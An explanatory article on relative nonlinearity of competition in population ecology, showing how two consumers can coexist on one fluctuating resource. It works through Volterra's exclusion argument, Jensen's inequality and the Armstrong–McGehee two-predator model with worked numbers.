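# Relative nonlinearity of competition: coexistence through different responses to a fluctuating resource

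## Competition for one resource under constant conditions

Relative nonlinearity of competition is a mechanism by which two species can coexist on one shared resource. It works when the resource fluctuates, the two species' growth rates are differently curved functions of it, and each species, when common, makes the resource fluctuate in a way that benefits its competitor. The mechanism is an exception to the older competitive exclusion principle, which holds that if nothing fluctuates, one of two species that depend on the same resource should eliminate the other.

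The principle has a mathematical core, and most of the vocabulary of the subject comes from it.

### Growth, uptake and the resource requirement

The per-capita growth rate of a consumer species, g(R), is the rate at which its population grows per individual when the resource is at level R (measured, for example, in milligrams of nitrate per litre or prey per hectare). At a rate of 0.1 per day the population grows by roughly a tenth each day, and at a negative rate it shrinks.

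How fast a population grows depends on how fast its members feed. The functional response is the rate at which one consumer takes up the resource at each resource level. Two shapes matter here:

- Linear: uptake = aR. Twice the resource means twice the uptake, without limit.
- Saturating: uptake = qR/(R + H). Uptake rises ever more slowly towards a maximum q, and reaches half of that maximum when R = H.

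A consumer with q = 10 prey a day and H = 20 eats 5 a day when there are 20 prey, 7.5 when there are 60, and only 9 when there are 180. When prey are abundant, extra prey add little to what the consumer eats because it is already busy or full.

If each unit of uptake adds c to growth, and individuals die at rate m, then the linear consumer has g(R) = caR − m and the saturating one has g(R) = cqR/(R + H) − m. Each species has a resource requirement, R*, which is the one resource level at which its births and deaths balance. The species declines below this level and grows above it. For the linear consumer, R* = m/(ca). For the saturating consumer, R* = mH/(cq − m), provided that cq is greater than m; otherwise no amount of food can sustain it. A species with a lower R* tolerates scarcity better, but it may grow more slowly than its competitor when food is abundant.

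### Volterra's argument

The mathematician Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, considered two species that eat the same food. Call them A and B, and their numbers N_A and N_B. With ample food, species i would grow at a per-capita rate ε_i. Each individual of A removes an amount h_A of the food, each individual of B an amount h_B, and the shortage slows each species in proportion to its own sensitivity γ_i:

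growth rate of species i = ε_i − γ_i (h_A N_A + h_B N_B)

The bracket is the total amount of food removed, which is the same for both species. Dividing each equation by its own γ and subtracting one from the other therefore cancels the bracket and leaves the constant ε_A/γ_A − ε_B/γ_B. If this constant is positive, the ratio of A to B (with each number raised to the power 1/γ) grows exponentially for ever. But A cannot grow for ever, because its own feeding stops its growth once N_A reaches ε_A/(γ_A h_A). So B must decline towards zero while A approaches that limit. The appetites h don't affect which species wins, only how many of its individuals the food supports.

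Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, express the same model in terms of the resource. R is the food that remains, a maximum R_max minus what the consumers have removed, and linear growth is g(R) = bR − m, where b is the product ca. Volterra's γ is then b and his ε is bR_max − m. His ratio ε/γ is therefore R_max − R*, so the species with the larger ratio has the lower R*.

Suppose both species have b = 0.1 per day, but m is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. Then R* is 4 for A and 5 for B. While the resource is above 5, both species grow and draw it down. Between 4 and 5, A still grows but B declines. A keeps growing until the resource falls to 4, where B's growth rate is 0.1 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.1 per day. The resource then stays at 4, so B continues to decline, halving about once a week.

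Volterra assumed that growth increases linearly with the resource, but for this kind of resource the assumption is unnecessary. Armstrong and McGehee prove that the species with the lowest R* excludes all others as long as growth rises with the resource, whatever the shape of the curve. Suppose species A has the lowest R* and the resource is exactly at that level. A then holds steady while every other species declines, and their deaths release resource, so the level rises. Once the resource is above A's R*, it can therefore never fall below it, so A grows without interruption towards its carrying capacity. The resource settles at a level too low for any other species to persist.

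The proof depends on how the resource is renewed. Armstrong and McGehee call a resource abiotic if the death of a consumer frees it at once, as the death of a barnacle frees a patch of rock. A living prey population takes time to recover, so its size depends on its own past as well as on the current number of consumers. With such a biotic resource, the numbers of consumers and prey can cycle, and the proof no longer applies.

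### What the argument assumes

Armstrong and McGehee list five simplifications in Volterra's model:

1. Density is all there is to know about a population. Age structure and the physiological state of individuals make no difference.
2. The species interact only through the resource. Growth depends on R and never directly on the number of competitors, so nobody fights or poisons anybody.
3. Space is uniform.
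4. The resource is uniform in quality. If it consists of food particles, they are alike in size and nutritional value.
5. Nothing depends explicitly on time. Parameters stay fixed, no outside force drives the system, and there are no time lags.

Coexistence becomes possible in many models that drop one of these five assumptions. Armstrong and McGehee cite two examples. Haigh and Maynard Smith dropped the first assumption and showed that two predators can share one prey species if they attack different life stages. Stewart and Levin, and separately Koch, dropped the fifth and showed that two species can share one resource in a varying environment. Relative nonlinearity is more surprising than either example because it can operate with all five assumptions in place, provided the consumers' own feeding causes the fluctuations.

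### Residents, invaders and the test for coexistence

Following two populations indefinitely is rarely practical, so ecologists usually ask whether each species can recover when it is rare. One species, the resident, is established and has settled into its usual dynamics. The other, the invader, arrives at very low density. The invader must be rare enough to have no effect on its surroundings, yet numerous enough that chance deaths do not decide its fate (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump 2018, *Chesson's coexistence theory*). Its invasion growth rate is its long-run average per-capita growth rate under those conditions. If each species has a positive invasion growth rate when the other is resident, the pair shows mutual invasibility.

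With linear growth and one resource the calculation takes a line. The resident holds the resource at its own requirement, R*_resident, so the invader grows at

b_invader × (R*_resident − R*_invader)

In the numerical example above, A's growth rate when invading B is 0.1 × (5 − 4) = +0.1 per day, and B's when invading A is 0.1 × (4 − 5) = −0.1 per day. The two rates always have opposite signs, so mutual invasibility is impossible.

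The mutual invasibility test can miss cases of coexistence. Barabás and colleagues describe a model in which neither species can grow from low density, because individuals do badly when too few of their own kind are around, yet both persist if both start out common. The test can also wrongly predict coexistence. In rock-paper-scissors competition, each of three species can invade when rare, but their fluctuations may keep growing and bring each in turn closer to extinction. Armstrong and McGehee warn that something similar is conceivable with two consumers on one living prey, so they treat mutual invasibility as strong evidence of coexistence rather than proof.

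### Stabilizing and equalizing effects

The sizes of the two invasion growth rates are informative, as well as their signs. In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), the ecologist Peter Chesson distinguished two ways in which a mechanism can promote coexistence. A stabilizing effect raises the growth of whichever species is rare. An equalizing effect reduces the average advantage of one species over the other, without favouring either species when it is rare.

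For two species, the mean of the two invasion growth rates measures stabilization. Each species' average fitness difference is its own rate minus that mean, which is positive for the better competitor and equally negative for the worse one. The slopes are equal here, but if the species differed in how steeply they respond to the resource, each rate would first have to be divided by the species' own slope b. Both species can invade only if stabilization exceeds the size of the average fitness difference. The table starts from species A and B as above and adds invented effects, all in units per day.

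| Case | Stabilization | Average fitness difference | A invades at | B invades at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant resource | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | A excludes B |
| Equalizing effect only | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | A excludes B, at half the speed |
| Stabilizing effect only | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.18 | −0.02 | A excludes B, slowly |
| Both effects | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.13 | +0.03 | Both persist |

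Bringing the two species' resource requirements (R*) closer together only delays exclusion, and even exactly equal requirements do not produce lasting coexistence. *Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (McGehee and Armstrong, 1977) explains why. When the two species have equal R*, the community can rest at any mixture from all A to all B, and nothing returns it to its previous mixture after a disturbance. Random disturbances therefore shift the mixture until one species is effectively extinct.

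The two effects are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Barabás and colleagues criticise ecologists who treat them as independent quantities, and recommend reading them as summary statistics of the invasion growth rates. The two effects are still useful for showing that stabilization is missing under constant conditions with linear growth and one resource. The scaled invasion growth rates are then R*_B − R*_A and R*_A − R*_B. Their mean is zero, so there is no stabilization, and any difference in requirements, however small, is enough for exclusion.

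### The paradox of the plankton

Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift near the surface of lakes and seas, can live together when they all compete for the same sorts of materials. They need light, carbon dioxide, compounds of nitrogen, sulphur and phosphorus, and some other elements, mostly in small amounts. Turbulence mixes the water, so species have little opportunity to occupy separate places. Nutrient-addition experiments had also shown that natural waters are strikingly short of nutrients, at least in summer, so competition should be severe and, by the exclusion principle, leave only one species.

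Hutchinson's own answer was that conditions change before any plankton species can exclude the others. He compared the time one species needs to replace another with the time seasonal change takes to alter conditions significantly. Where replacement is much faster, as with laboratory animals in controlled conditions, exclusion runs to completion. Where it is much slower, as with birds and mammals, each competitor has to be adapted to the full range of conditions anyway. Organisms with generations of days or weeks, including plankton, fall in between. But he noted that an environment variable enough to keep interrupting competition should also cause chance extinctions, yet the sediments of Linsley Pond in Connecticut contain the same dominant diatoms together over long periods.

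A second difficulty is that fluctuations in the resource need not slow or prevent exclusion. Barabás and colleagues, who count Hutchinson's paper among several that credit fluctuations with doing so, show this with two species that compete for nest sites and whose growth is linear in the fraction of sites that are empty. Even if disturbance makes that fraction fluctuate widely, the suitably scaled gap between the species widens at a constant rate equal to the difference between their R* values, because the fluctuating term cancels at every moment, just as Volterra's bracket did. Variation can slow or prevent exclusion only if it affects the two species differently. They may do well under different environmental conditions, which is the basis of another mechanism, the storage effect, or they may respond to the resource along differently curved functions, which is the basis of relative nonlinearity.

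Plankton may not be the clearest example of these ideas. Hutchinson also considered predators that hold back particular species, algae that live on vitamins produced by others, and lake species that live mainly on the bottom near the shore and only visit open water. More recently, some researchers have questioned whether the algae compete at all. They reason, as Sidik reports in *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?*, that each cell uses the nutrients immediately around it and does not move easily through the water, so neighbours may hardly affect each other.

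### Two assumptions to relax together

The exclusion results rule out stable coexistence on a single resource if either growth is linear in the resource or densities settle to constant values.

Two species with different resource requirements cannot coexist on one resource at constant densities, because both would need zero growth at the same resource level, and that level would have to equal both requirements. McGehee and Armstrong prove more generally that species cannot coexist stably at fixed densities on fewer resources than there are species, whatever the shape of their growth curves. They also show that species with linear growth cannot all persist on so few resources, even if their densities keep changing.

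Neither premise is especially realistic. Linear growth implies that a population's growth rate rises without limit as food becomes more plentiful, and predators and prey that cycle indefinitely should count as coexisting. Either premise alone is enough to imply exclusion. When Armstrong and McGehee drop both, so that at least one growth curve bends and the resource keeps fluctuating, two consumers can persist on a single prey.

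## How a fluctuating resource changes average growth

A population that lives on a fluctuating resource grows at some times and shrinks at others. Whether it increases or declines in the long run depends on its average per-capita growth rate. For example, ten days at +0.1 per day followed by ten days at −0.1 per day return it to its original size. A resident that neither dies out nor increases indefinitely therefore has an average growth rate of zero. A constant resource must then be at the resident's R*, but a fluctuating resource can have an average level above R*, sometimes high enough to support a competitor with a higher R*.

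Two invented species are enough to show how this works. Rates are per day and the resource is in arbitrary units.

- Species 1 has a saturating response: g₁(R) = R/(R + 1) − 0.5, so its R* is 1.
- Species 2 has a linear response: g₂(R) = 0.4R − 0.48, so its R* is 1.2.

When the resource level is constant, species 1 outcompetes species 2. Species 1 holds the resource at 1, where species 2's growth rate is 0.4 × 1 − 0.48 = −0.08 per day, so its population halves about every nine days.

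### Jensen's inequality

If the resource alternates between 0.5 and 2, with equal time at each level, its mean is 1.25. Species 1 would grow at 0.056 per day if the resource stayed constant at 1.25. But in the alternating environment, it shrinks at 0.167 per day half the time and grows at 0.167 per day the other half, so its average growth rate is zero.

The difference comes from the bend in species 1's growth curve. Raising the resource from 0.5 to 1.25 adds 0.222 to its growth rate, but an equal increase from 1.25 to 2 adds only 0.111, so the gain when the resource is plentiful doesn't make up for the loss when it is scarce. For species 2, each increase adds 0.3, so the gain and loss cancel. Its average growth rate is (−0.28 + 0.32)/2 = +0.02, the same as at a constant 1.25.

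This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. For a resource that varies:

- Saturating curve: average growth is below growth at the average resource level.
- Linear curve: the two are equal.
- Accelerating curve: average growth is above growth at the average resource level.

In *The fallacy of the average*, Denny (2017) explains the rule by drawing a straight line between the two points on the curve that the organism visits. If the organism spends equal time at each, the line's midpoint is its average performance. A saturating curve passes above the line, and an accelerating curve passes below it. As an example of an accelerating curve, Denny uses a cold-blooded animal whose metabolic rate triples with every 10 °C of warming. If the animal spends half its time at 10 °C and half at 20 °C, its average rate is twice its rate at 10 °C.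 At a steady 15 °C, its rate would be only about 1.7 times its rate at 10 °C.

Some curves accelerate at first and then level off. For example, a predator may get better at catching prey as they become more common, until it has all it can eat. *Jensen's Inequality and the Impact of Short-Term Environmental Variability* points out that the average over a fluctuating resource can then be above or below the value at the average resource level.

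Ruel and Ayres (1999), in *Jensen's Inequality Predicts Effects of Environmental Variation*, recommended the rule to ecologists because the shape of a response is enough to predict the direction of the effect. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the curve bends and how widely conditions vary, and for small swings it is roughly proportional to the variance. Denny compares two hypothetical animals at an average of 30 °C, one that tolerates a broad range of temperatures and a specialist that tolerates only a narrow range. Alternating the temperature between 3 °C above and 3 °C below the average reduces the tolerant animal's performance by 6% and that of the specialist, whose curve bends more sharply, by 30%. When the swings are 4 °C in each direction, the losses are 11% and 66%.

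### A test with bacteria

*A distinct growth physiology enhances bacterial growth under rapid nutrient fluctuations* (Nguyen, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment very close to the two-level example. The researchers attached *E. coli* cells to the floor of a tiny channel and switched the liquid flowing over them between a weak and a strong nutrient broth, with equal time in each. Other cells received a steady supply of weak, strong or average-strength broth.

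The steady growth rate was 1.07 doublings per hour in the weak broth, 2.86 in the strong one and 2.31 at average strength. The mean of the weak and strong rates is 1.97, so Jensen's inequality predicts that alternating between the two should reduce growth by about 15% compared with a constant broth of average strength.

| Length of one full cycle | Growth (doublings per hour) |
|---|---|
| Steady average | 2.31 |
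| Prediction from Jensen's inequality | 1.97 |
| 30 seconds | 1.93 |
| 5 minutes | 1.53 |
| 15 minutes | 1.15 |
| 60 minutes | 1.15 |

The effect was in the predicted direction at every switching speed, but its size was close to the prediction only at 30 seconds. The prediction assumes that cells immediately reach the steady growth rate for their new conditions. Real cells take time to adjust, and with longer cycles this delay reduced growth further, beyond the loss from curvature. However, the cells adapted to repeated switching and lost only 38% as much growth as Nguyen and colleagues had expected from the cells' response to a single switch.

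Denny warns of the same problem with temperature. A short spell of heat can harden an animal against the next one or damage it, so a curve measured under constant conditions may underestimate or overestimate its performance. This matters for competition because two species may adjust at different speeds. The calculations that follow assume that growth depends only on the current resource level. Where this is false, the calculated invasion growth rates could be too high or too low.

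### Each species can invade the other

Suppose species 1 is resident and its feeding makes the resource alternate between 0.5 and 2. The average growth rate of species 1 is zero, as a resident's must be. But the mean resource level is now 1.25, above the 1.2 that species 2 needs, so species 2 invades at +0.02 per day.

Suppose instead that species 2 is resident and holds the resource steady at 1.2. Species 1 then invades at a rate of 1.2/2.2 − 0.5, or about +0.045 per day. Both invasion growth rates are positive, so the two species are mutually invasible, although species 1 would exclude species 2 at any constant resource level it could maintain.

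The lecture notes *More competitors than resources* explain that a saturating consumer needs a higher average resource level to maintain its population when the resource fluctuates more widely. A linear consumer's average growth depends only on the average resource level.

Species 2 therefore benefits only if the swings are wide enough. In this example species 1 averages zero whenever the resource spends equal time at two levels whose product is 1, which makes it easy to vary the width:

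| Resource alternates between | Mean resource | Species 1, average growth | Species 2, average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 1.00 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 and 1.25 | 1.03 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 0.67 and 1.5 | 1.08 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 0.25 and 4 | 2.13 | 0 | +0.37 |

Species 2 breaks even when the resource alternates between about 0.54 and 1.86.

### Gleaners and opportunists

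Ecologists call a pair like this a gleaner, which does better when the resource is scarce, and an opportunist, which does better when it is abundant. In the example, the two species grow equally fast at a resource level of about 1.41. Species 1, the gleaner, grows faster just below that level, and species 2, the opportunist, grows faster above it.

In *Extending the gleaner–opportunist trade-off*, Yamamichi and Letten (2022) trace the idea of this trade-off to MacArthur, who distinguished "equilibrium" from "opportunistic" species in 1960. They trace the coexistence argument to Stewart and Levin's 1973 work on seasonal supply. The name "gleaner–opportunist" apparently comes from Grover, who in 1990 defined the gleaner as having a low R* and a low maximum growth rate, and the opportunist as having a high R* and a high maximum growth rate.

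It is less clear how common the trade-off is. Kiørboe and Thomas (2020), in *Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner-exploiter trade-off*, looked for it in feeding data from more than 500 species, from single-celled flagellates to large mammals. They compared each species' maximum clearance rate, which governs how fast it can collect scarce food, with its maximum ingestion rate when food is plentiful. The two rates rose together in every group of organisms examined, whereas a trade-off would make one fall as the other rises. Correcting for body mass weakened the relationship but did not reverse it, so some species feed faster than others whether food is scarce or plentiful.

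This is good evidence against a general trade-off in feeding, but coexistence depends on population growth, which also includes losses. Suppose a fast-living species takes up twice as much food as a slow one at every resource level, but also uses more energy and dies sooner:

- Fast species: growth = 2R/(R + 1) − 0.8
- Slow species: growth = R/(R + 1) − 0.3

The slow species grows faster when R is below 1 and the fast one when R is above 1, so they are a gleaner and an opportunist in their growth even though there is no trade-off in feeding. How often this happens in nature is unknown. Yamamichi and Letten attribute the shortage of evidence to the work of measuring population growth at many resource levels, which is especially slow for long-lived plants and animals.

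### Why the growth curves must cross

Coexistence through resource fluctuations alone requires some trade-off of this kind. Suppose that species 1 is resident and grows faster than species 2 at every resource level that occurs. Then g₂ is always below g₁, so its average is also lower. Because species 1 is resident, its average growth rate is zero, so the average for species 2 is negative and it cannot invade.

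The proof holds for continuous curves of any shape and for fluctuations of any timing or cause. To invade, each species must grow faster than the other at some resource level that occurs while the other is resident. Because the curves are continuous, they must cross somewhere between those two levels.

Two species whose growth curves differ in curvature cannot coexist through this mechanism unless the curves also cross. For example, species 2 could be replaced with a competitor that grows at R/(R + 2) − 0.5 per day. Its curve bends less sharply than that of species 1 over most of the range, but lies below it at every positive resource level. At a constant resource level of 1, the competitor declines at 0.167 per day. If species 1 makes the resource alternate between 0.5 and 2, the competitor declines at 0.15 per day, and between 0.1 and 10, at 0.06. Even at the unrealistic extremes of 0.01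 and 100, it still declines at 0.007. The fluctuations help it relative to species 1, and wider swings help it more, but they can never raise its average growth rate above zero.

The resource must also reach the level where the curves cross. The original species 2 grows faster than species 1 only above 1.41. If the resource alternates between 0.8 and 1.25, species 2 grows at +0.02 in the better periods, but species 1 grows at +0.056 and also declines more slowly in the worse ones, so species 2 loses overall. Swings between 0.67 and 1.5 pass the crossing point, but species 2's advantage at 1.5 is too small to make up for its disadvantage at 0.67.

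Growth curves can cross in ways that don't fit Grover's definition. Yamamichi and Letten simulate a species with both the lower R* and the higher maximum growth rate, so it is both gleaner and opportunist by that definition. Its competitor still persists because it declines more slowly when the resource is nearly gone. In another simulation, the curves cross twice, and one species grows faster at very low and very high resource levels while the other grows faster in between. Yamamichi and Letten therefore suggest using "gleaner" for the species that wins in stable conditions and "opportunist" for the one that gains from fluctuations. This definition is less intuitive but covers more cases of coexistence.

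Two species can also have crossing growth curves and still be unable to coexist. For example, the fast feeder's growth rate is always twice the slow feeder's, minus 0.2. When the slow species is resident and its growth rate averages zero, the fast one must average −0.2 per day, however the resource fluctuates. When the fast species is resident, the slow one must average +0.1 per day, so the slow species always wins. The same thing happens whenever one growth curve is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Any two straight lines are related this way, which is why fluctuations can't help species with linear growth coexist, even if their lines cross.

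### Which species makes the swings wider

Species 1 and 2 can coexist only if the resource fluctuates more when species 1 is common. Alternation between 0.54 and 1.86 is the break-even point for both of them. With wider swings under species 1, species 2 can invade. With narrower swings under species 2, whose residence always keeps the mean at 1.2, species 1 can invade. This gives four possible outcomes:

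| Swings while species 1 is resident | Swings while species 2 is resident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Narrow | Each can invade the other |
| Narrow | Narrow | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| Wide | Wide | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| Narrow | Wide | Neither can invade the other |

Fluctuations can reverse which species wins instead of allowing both to coexist. If weather keeps the resource alternating between 0.4 and 2 even when species 2 is resident, species 1 has an average growth rate of −0.024 per day and cannot return. When neither species can invade, the one that establishes first maintains the conditions that keep the other out, which Yamamichi and Letten describe as a priority effect.

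Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, ask when the gleaner would be the one to widen the swings, and find that it depends on the source of the variation:

- **Cycles between consumers and their resource.** The gleaner can cause these by feeding quickly when the resource is low. Coexistence is possible.
- **A fluctuating supply.** The gleaner's numbers respond more weakly to a surplus, so it leaves more of the variation in place. Coexistence is again possible.
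- **Random variation in the resource's own birth and death rates.** The swings then tend to grow with the average amount of resource. Since the gleaner keeps that amount lower, it also reduces the swings, which works against coexistence.

When the supply fluctuates, their argument depends on the slope of each species' growth curve at that species' R*. If the slope is steep, a small surplus of the resource produces many new consumers, which soon eat the surplus. In the worked example, the slope is 0.25 for species 1, the gleaner, and 0.4 for species 2, so the gleaner does regulate the resource more weakly.

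Johnson and Hastings go too far in saying that this is necessarily so. If the death rate of species 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its R* drops to 0.11 and the slope of its growth curve there rises to 0.81, twice that of species 2, yet it is still the gleaner. Yamamichi and Letten also simulate a gleaner that stabilizes the resource and an opportunist that destabilizes it. The growth curves show which species would gain from wider swings, but finding out which species causes the swings requires a model of the resource itself.

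## Two consumers and one prey: the Armstrong–McGehee model

In 1974 Koch published a computer simulation of two predators that share one prey species in a uniform and unchanging environment. Both predators had saturating responses, and both persisted, with numbers that rose and fell in what looked like a regular cycle. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Two Competitors on One Resource*, explained that Koch had dropped Volterra's assumptions that the resource responds immediately to the number of consumers and that consumers grow in proportion to the resource. Koch's prey had to breed before they could recover, and his predators had a maximum growth rate.

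A simulation covers a limited time, so Koch's result could in principle have been a very slow exclusion. McGehee and Armstrong published a proof in 1977 that this kind of coexistence is possible. In 1980 Armstrong and McGehee explained the mechanism with a simpler example, in which only one of the predators has a saturating response.

### The three equations

N₁ and N₂ are the densities of the two predators and R is the density of their prey. Species 1 has the saturating response and species 2 the linear one.

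dN₁/dt = N₁ [c₁qR/(R + H) − m₁]

dN₂/dt = N₂ [c₂aR − m₂]

dR/dt = R [r(1 − R/K) − qN₁/(R + H) − aN₂]

Each predator population changes at a rate equal to its size times its per-capita growth rate, g(R). In the prey equation, r(1 − R/K) is the per-capita growth rate without predators, which is close to r when prey are rare and falls to zero at the carrying capacity K. The last two terms are the per-capita rates at which species 1 and species 2 kill prey, each equal to that predator's total uptake divided by the number of prey.

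| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m₁, m₂ | Death rates of the predators | 0.1, 0.11 |
| c₁, c₂ | Predators gained per unit of prey eaten | 0.3, 0.33 |
| q | Maximum uptake by one predator of species 1 | 0.5 |
| H (F in the 1980 paper) | Prey density at which species 1 feeds at half its maximum rate | 50 |
| a | Uptake by one predator of species 2, per unit of prey density | 0.003 |
| r | Maximum growth rate of the prey | 0.1 |
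| K | Carrying capacity of the prey | 300 |

The units of time and density are arbitrary. The two resource requirements follow from setting each predator's growth rate to zero:

- R*₁ = m₁H/(c₁q − m₁) = (0.1 × 50)/(0.15 − 0.1) = 100
- R*₂ = m₂/(c₂a) = 0.11/0.00099 ≈ 111, which Armstrong and McGehee round to 110

Species 1 would win at a constant prey density, but species 2 grows much faster when prey are abundant. Their growth curves cross at a prey density of about 116. At a density of 200, species 2 grows at 0.088 per unit of time and species 1 at 0.020.

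### Species 1 can invade species 2

Alone with the prey, species 2 settles at a density of about 21 and holds the prey at 111. McGehee and Armstrong prove that the two populations reach this steady state from any starting numbers. With a linear response, each prey individual's risk of being eaten depends only on how many predators there are. If prey rise above 111, crowding slows their population growth and the predators increase, and both effects push prey density back down.

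At 111 prey, species 1 has a growth rate of 0.15 × 111/161 − 0.1, or about +0.0034, so it grows slowly, doubling about every 200 time units. Since species 1 grows at any prey density above its own requirement, it can invade whenever R*₂ is greater than R*₁.

### Why species 1 makes the prey cycle

Species 1 also has a steady state with the prey, at 100 prey and 20 predators, but this one is unstable. When prey increase, predators that are already busy or full eat little more, so each prey individual is safer in a larger population. With 20 predators of species 1, the rates per prey individual are:

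| Prey density | Growth before predation | Deaths from predation | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.0700 | 0.0714 | −0.0014 |
| 100 | 0.0667 | 0.0667 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.0633 | 0.0625 | +0.0008 |

A small change in the number of prey therefore leads to further change in the same direction, until the number of predators changes enough to reverse it.

Crowding among the prey works against this. Each additional prey lowers the growth of the others by r/K, but also lowers their risk from predation by about qN₁/(R + H)². The steady state is unstable if the reduction in risk is larger. At the steady state, qN₁ equals r(1 − R*₁/K)(R*₁ + H), and substituting this into the comparison leaves a simple condition:

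K > H + 2R*₁

In the example, the right-hand side is 250 and K is 300, so species 1 and its prey cycle. If K were 240, both populations would settle to a steady state with 100 prey, and species 2 could not invade.

The cycle is wide because species 1 responds slowly. When predators are few, the prey multiply towards their carrying capacity. Species 1 then increases, but even at 200 prey it takes about 35 time units to double. It keeps increasing until prey density falls back to 100, and by then there are more than 30 predators, but the prey can sustain only 20. The predators drive the prey down to about 25 and then starve. By the time only five or six predators remain, the prey have recovered and the cycle begins again.

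### Species 2 can invade the cycle

By Jensen's inequality, species 1 can average zero growth over its cycle only if mean prey density exceeds its requirement. In a numerical solution of the equations, prey density swings between roughly 25 and 240, with a mean of about 140.

Species 2's invasion growth rate is its average over the same cycle. If the cycle lasts T time units and R̄ is the mean prey density, then:

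(1/T) ∫ (c₂aR − m₂) dt = c₂aR̄ − m₂

This is positive if R̄ is greater than m₂/(c₂a), which is R*₂. In the example it is about 0.00099 × 140 − 0.11, or +0.03. Combining this with the condition for species 1 gives the condition for mutual invasibility:

R*₁ < R*₂ < R̄

Here R*₁ = 100, R*₂ = 111 and R̄ = 140, so R*₂ lies between R*₁ and R̄. R̄ exceeds R*₁ only because species 1 has a saturating response and the prey population cycles. If species 1 had a linear response, or if it held the prey population steady, R̄ would equal R*₁ and R*₂ could not lie between them.

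Armstrong and McGehee checked the argument by simulation. They started species 1 and the prey close to their cycle, and at time 194 added species 2 at a density of 0.01. Species 2 increased, and the three populations settled into what appeared to be a new cycle. They got the same cycle when they added a little of species 1 to a steady population of species 2 and prey.

As species 2 becomes established, it weakens the fluctuations that allowed it to invade. In the new cycle, its average growth rate must also be zero, and because its response is linear, mean prey density must be exactly 111. The mean has fallen from about 140, so the fluctuations must have become smaller. If they followed a sine wave, prey density would range from about 52 to 170. The fluctuations cannot disappear, because species 1 would increase at a steady prey density of 111 and start the cycle again.

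### Two saturating predators

Armstrong and McGehee gave species 2 a linear response only to simplify the explanation. Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman (1978), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Competing Predators*, studied the more realistic case in which both predators have saturating responses, as in Koch's simulation. They found that the predators coexisted for a wide range of parameters, but only when the populations cycled.

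Hsu and colleagues also found that one predator must have both the smaller half-saturation constant (H) and the smaller ratio of birth rate to death rate. This predator feeds at close to its maximum rate even when prey are fairly scarce, but when prey are abundant it multiplies more slowly, relative to its losses, than its competitor. The researchers compare it to a "K-strategist", a species that competes well in crowded conditions, and its competitor to an "r-strategist", which multiplies quickly when food is plentiful.

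This trade-off is necessary but not sufficient. The carrying capacity of the prey must also be intermediate:

- **K too small:** the K-strategist wins.
- **K intermediate:** both persist. The range is wider if the predators' half-saturation constants differ more.
- **K too large:** the r-strategist wins.

The result for small K agrees with the condition for cycles, since a low carrying capacity keeps the prey steady and the predator with the lower requirement then wins. The result for large K has no equivalent in the 1980 example, because a linear species 2 always holds the prey steady at 111, so species 1 can return however rich the environment is. A saturating r-strategist, however, can cause cycles of its own, and it can keep the K-strategist out only while the prey fluctuate. Without cycles, it would hold the prey at its own, higher requirement, and the K-strategist could invade.

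### What the simulations leave open

Positive invasion growth rates do not prove that the predators coexist. Species 2 increases when species 1 and the prey are cycling, but declines at 0.011 per unit of time when they are near their unstable steady state of 100 prey. Armstrong and McGehee describe how species 2 might invade the cycle and then decline in a way that leaves species 1 and the prey close to that steady state. Species 2 would always recover as the cycle slowly built up again, but its lowest density could be closer to zero each time.

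*Permanence via invasion graphs* (2022) clarifies when the invasion test is enough to establish permanence, a strong form of coexistence in which every species eventually stays above a fixed minimum density, whatever the starting densities. It shows that in models that meet certain technical assumptions, the signs of the invasion growth rates determine permanence, provided that no sequence of invasions leads back to the community it started from. Such a test is awkward to apply to the two-predator model because species 2's growth rate when rare is positive on the cycle and negative at the steady state.

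The two predators are not permanent in this sense. *Coexistence in competition models with density-dependent mortality* (Ruan, Ardito and colleagues, 2007) points out that a permanent system would have a steady state with all three species present, and this one does not. In the 1980 example, if the system starts on a thin line of densities with both predators present, it moves to the steady state with 100 prey and species 2 dies out. This matters little in practice, since the slightest disturbance moves the system off the line, but a proof of coexistence has to exclude those starting points.

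### The attractor-block proof

McGehee and Armstrong's proof does this geometrically. The state of the system is a point in a space with three axes, one for the density of each species. An attractor block is a region of this space that the moving point can enter but never leave, because everywhere on its boundary the populations change in a direction that moves the point inwards. If the block does not touch the faces of the space, where one of the densities is zero, no species can approach extinction from any starting point inside it.

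They construct a block shaped like a solid doughnut. They start with two identical predators whose responses are linear, then make five changes to the predators' responses and the prey's growth. Each change is small enough for the previous block to remain valid. The changes make species 1's steady state with the prey unstable and let them cut a hole through the block, which removes the points where the populations could stay constant. The last two changes let each predator increase when it is rare, which moves the block away from the faces.

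The proof shows only that some systems with two predators and one prey tend strongly towards coexistence. It uses predators that are nearly alike, with response curves chosen to make the proof work. The evidence for coexistence with requirements of 100 and 111 is still the invasion calculation and the simulation.

McGehee and Armstrong expected the populations inside the block to approach a regular cycle, but could not prove that such a cycle ever attracts them. Mathematicians have since proved this in particular cases. According to *Number and Stability of Relaxation Oscillations for Predator-Prey Systems* (2018), Liu, Xiao and Yi did so for prey that grow much faster than their predators. *Hybrid Bifurcations* (2023) notes that earlier proofs required that assumption, a predator close to extinction, or a small change to a system with a conserved quantity. The paper itself proves that two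 predators whose feeding rates saturate can have a stable cycle in which both are common. *Global Continuation of Stable Periodic Orbits in Systems of Competing Predators* (2025) explains that this proof applies when the predators' resource requirements are almost equal.

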